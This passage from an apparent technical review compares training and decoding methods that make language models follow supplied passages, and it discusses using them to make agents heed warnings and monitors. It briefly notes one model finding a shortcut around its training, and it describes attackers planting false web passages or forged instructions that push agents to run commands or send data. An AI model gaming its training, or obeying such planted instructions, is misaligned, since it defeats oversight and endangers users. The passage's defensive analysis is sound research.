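F is the logarithm of how many times more probable the faithful answer is than before training, and S is the same for the stubborn answer. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between F and S counts. When training starts, F and S are both zero, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the faithful answer and halving that of the stubborn one lowers the loss to 0.22.

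The table gives the share of answers that followed the false passage on questions about a single fact. The prompt in the third column presents the passage as somebody's opinion and tells the model to answer accordingly.

| Model | Before training | Special prompt | Imitating faithful answers | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
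| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Imitation hardly helped, perhaps because it never directly penalises the answer that ignores the passage. Preference optimization also improved results beyond passages, raising Mistral's accuracy from 53.6% to 74.2% on a test where the prompt states changes to known facts and shows one worked example. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since the model got better at using stated corrections as well as retrieved text. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with no passage, scores changed by about two points at most.

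A later comparison in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* found less consistent gains on the same kind of question. Preference optimization raised the share of answers that exactly matched the passage from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.0% to 52.7% for Mistral 7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share barely changed, from 64.2% to 63.9%.

The paper's own method, ProbeRAG, splits the passages into single statements and keeps the most relevant ones. A probe on the model's hidden state then classifies each statement by whether it contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and software puts markers around those that do. Fine-tuning adds a loss that falls as the model's attention to the marked text increases. With this method, all three models matched the passage in more than 91% of answers. Performance peaked when the attention loss made up 10% to 30% of the total and declined beyond that, even as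 attention to the marked text kept rising.

A similar approach could work for a monitor's role or for warnings. Instead of false passages, training would use episodes in which the agent's transcript looks normal and only the warning reveals the problem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues followed this principle when they trained Llama 3 8B with swapped roles, which worked until the model found another shortcut.

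### Models that never store the facts

Another way to remove redundancy is to keep the model from storing the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained from scratch on text in which software had replaced names with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, but the number means nothing outside that document. The model can therefore follow who did what in a passage without storing facts about anyone. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and the passages, then restores them in the answer.

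The table compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens with and without names.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD without the passage, accuracy | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| SQuAD with the passage, accuracy | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Natural Questions with retrieved passages, score | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Natural Questions with retrieved passages, abstained | 11% | 19% |
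| Natural Questions with an optional search tool, score | 38.2 | 44.9 |
| Share of those questions on which the model searched | 41% | 56% |
| Answers without support in the search results | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The model without stored facts searched more often and made fewer unsupported claims. Cohen and colleagues describe relative gains of 20% to 25% on all three datasets they used with retrieved passages. Their figures for Natural Questions and TriviaQA roughly match that, but on FEVER, a claim-checking test, the rise from 79.6 to 84.2 is a relative gain of only 6%.

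Part of the benefit could come from the placeholders themselves, which mark each name as a person or a place and give the model a short list of candidates to copy. Cohen and colleagues tried corrupting the training text in other ways, such as shuffling the names, and this helped only slightly. But those controls lack the same hints, so they don't rule out this explanation. Cohen and colleagues also report that the trends held when they varied the anonymisation at the time of use.

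The models are tiny by current standards, and most users want an assistant that knows things. Still, the experiment is good evidence that in retrieval, stored knowledge competes with supplied text. It is weaker evidence about warnings, because a warning usually competes with the agent's own plan and transcript, which removing names would not weaken.

### Comparing outputs with and without the context

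All these remedies change how a model learns. *Contrastive decoding* leaves the weights alone and changes how software picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every word, once with the supplied context and once without it. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and the software combines them:

new score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

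It then turns the new scores into probabilities. The result gives more probability to words that the context made more likely and less to those the model would have chosen anyway. With α = 1, a word's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the context, divided by its probability without it.

One of their examples asks how many World Cups Argentina has won. The passage lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA, whose training data were older, still answered "Two". The probabilities below are invented, and the last row combines all other words.

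| Next word | With the passage | Without it | Squared and divided | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 15.5% |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 79.5% |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.0% |

On questions with altered passages, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA's 30-billion-parameter version from 9.6% to 37.7%.

The same arithmetic can spoil a correct answer when the passage agrees with what the model knows. Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.80 both with and without the passage, while another name in the passage rises from 0.01 to 0.15. Squaring each name's probability with the passage and dividing by its probability without it gives 0.80 for the right name and 2.25 for the other, so the model picks the wrong name. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) includes a real example. Asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*,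 Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "Rashida Jones", but with contrastive decoding it gave the character's name. Across six models, contrastive decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' knowledge and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages.

Lee, Park and Lim reduce this damage by making two separate comparisons, one replacing the passage with an unrelated one and the other replacing the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The instruction has little effect when the passage and memory agree, so they can amplify that effect more strongly without spoiling correct answers. Their version gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, using about three times as much computation as normal generation.

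Results also vary between studies. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, the original method lowered scores on ConFiQA for all three models. Lee, Park and Lim found an average gain of 3.5 points on ConFiQA, although their six models include versions of the same three. Prompts and settings may explain the difference, but anyone considering the method should test it on their own system first.

The closest test for oversight uses instructions that conflict with a memorised quotation, such as ending "Better late than" with the word "early". Comparing each prompt with one that asked for a different ending raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.0%. Software could similarly compare the probabilities of an agent's next action with and without a warning. Because this method relies on the difference between the two, it can help only if the warning already shifts the probabilities somewhat. It would not help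 an agent that encodes a warning without letting it affect the action. These trials also mostly involve short answers, so they don't show what happens when the software alters every word of a long plan.

### The price of forcing a model to use a channel

Much of this progress counts as success only because the tests mark an answer correct when it repeats a false passage. A model that follows 92.3% of ConFiQA's passages repeats a falsehood in 92.3% of its answers, and an attacker who can edit a web page could exploit that. Contrastive decoding amplifies a planted claim as readily as a true one, and Lee, Park and Lim advise operators to check passages from sources they do not control. A model without stored facts has even less protection, because it has no knowledge of its own to check a claim against. Cohen and colleagues' models got better at abstaining when evidence was missing, not when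 it was false.

The obvious reply is that training must include cases where the channel is wrong. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning, an earlier method that Ju and colleagues describe, mixes irrelevant passages with contradictory ones for this reason. The fine-tuning in *Seeing or Knowing?* similarly included examples with an instruction to ignore the image.

But training on examples where the channel is wrong helps only if the model can tell them from examples where it is right. Suppose a channel and the model's own answer disagree in 100 examples, with the channel right in 70 and the model right in 30. If the examples look alike, the model does best by always following the channel, which gives 70 right answers. Adding false examples until the channel is usually wrong would just teach the model to always ignore it. Now suppose a visible sign of error, such as a conflict with the logs, appears in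 20 of the 30 false cases and 5 of the 70 true ones. Following the channel except when the sign appears gives 65 + 20 = 85 right answers. Training data therefore need realistic signs of error as well as errors. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues reduced trust in false search results by less than five points, since all the results in their test agreed on the same plausible falsehood.

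How much an agent should trust a warning depends on the action requested. If an agent obeys a false instruction to pause and check with a person, it usually loses only time. If it obeys a forged instruction to run a command or send data, the harm could be much greater. Engineers could therefore train agents to stop readily when asked, but to demand stronger evidence before taking new actions. Frequent false alarms would still make such an agent nearly useless, and an attacker could stop it at will.

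### Where each remedy applies

The table also covers remedies from earlier sections, including rewards for using a channel and runtime rules such as READ-GATE. "Tested" means someone has tried the remedy, or a close version of it, on that kind of channel, whether or not it worked.

| Remedy | Tool outputs | Retrieved evidence | Oversight signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient modulation | Doubtful: the model can already read the output, so it has no slow branch to help | Doubtful: scaling gradients can't replace the error that memory has removed | Doubtful: a warning predicts little without its task |
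| Hiding the stronger input | Plausible: engineers can hide other text that gives the same result | Plausible: hiding names in training made models rely more on passages | Plausible: engineers can hide the evidence that a warning repeats |
| Training inputs apart first | Tested: tool use rose after ReTool's warm start but fell to zero after Pixel Reasoner's | Plausible: models can practise on passages before other training | Plausible: training could start with episodes that depend on warnings |
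| Cross-modal distillation | Doubtful: text has no encoder of its own | Doubtful: text has no encoder of its own | Doubtful: it could erase what makes a warning informative |
| Filtering for context-critical examples | Plausible: several teams chose hard questions, but none isolated the effect | Tested: it prevented most of the decline in reliance on the prompt | Plausible: few ordinary episodes would pass the filter, so engineers would have to write more |
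| Counterfactual data | Plausible: altered results would make the output necessary, but could teach blind trust | Tested: large gains for most models, none for Qwen3-8B | Tested for roles only: swapped roles helped until the model found a new shortcut |
| Suppressing stored facts | Tested: small models searched more and made fewer unsupported claims | Tested: scores rose on all three datasets | Doubtful: a warning competes with the agent's plan, not with stored facts |
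| Rewards for using a channel | Tested: a bonus kept Pixel Reasoner's model using its operations | Plausible: a reward could compare answers with and without the passage | Doubtful: it could reward obedience to false alarms |
| Contrastive decoding | Plausible: the same comparison is possible, but long tasks are untested | Tested: gains on contradictory passages in some studies, losses in another | Plausible: it helped with instructions that conflict with a memorised quotation |
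| Runtime rules | Tested: a confidence threshold raised average accuracy by 4 to 7.5 points | Tested: READ-GATE helped agents that skipped reading | Tested: blocking made agents safer on computer tasks but had mixed results on household tasks |
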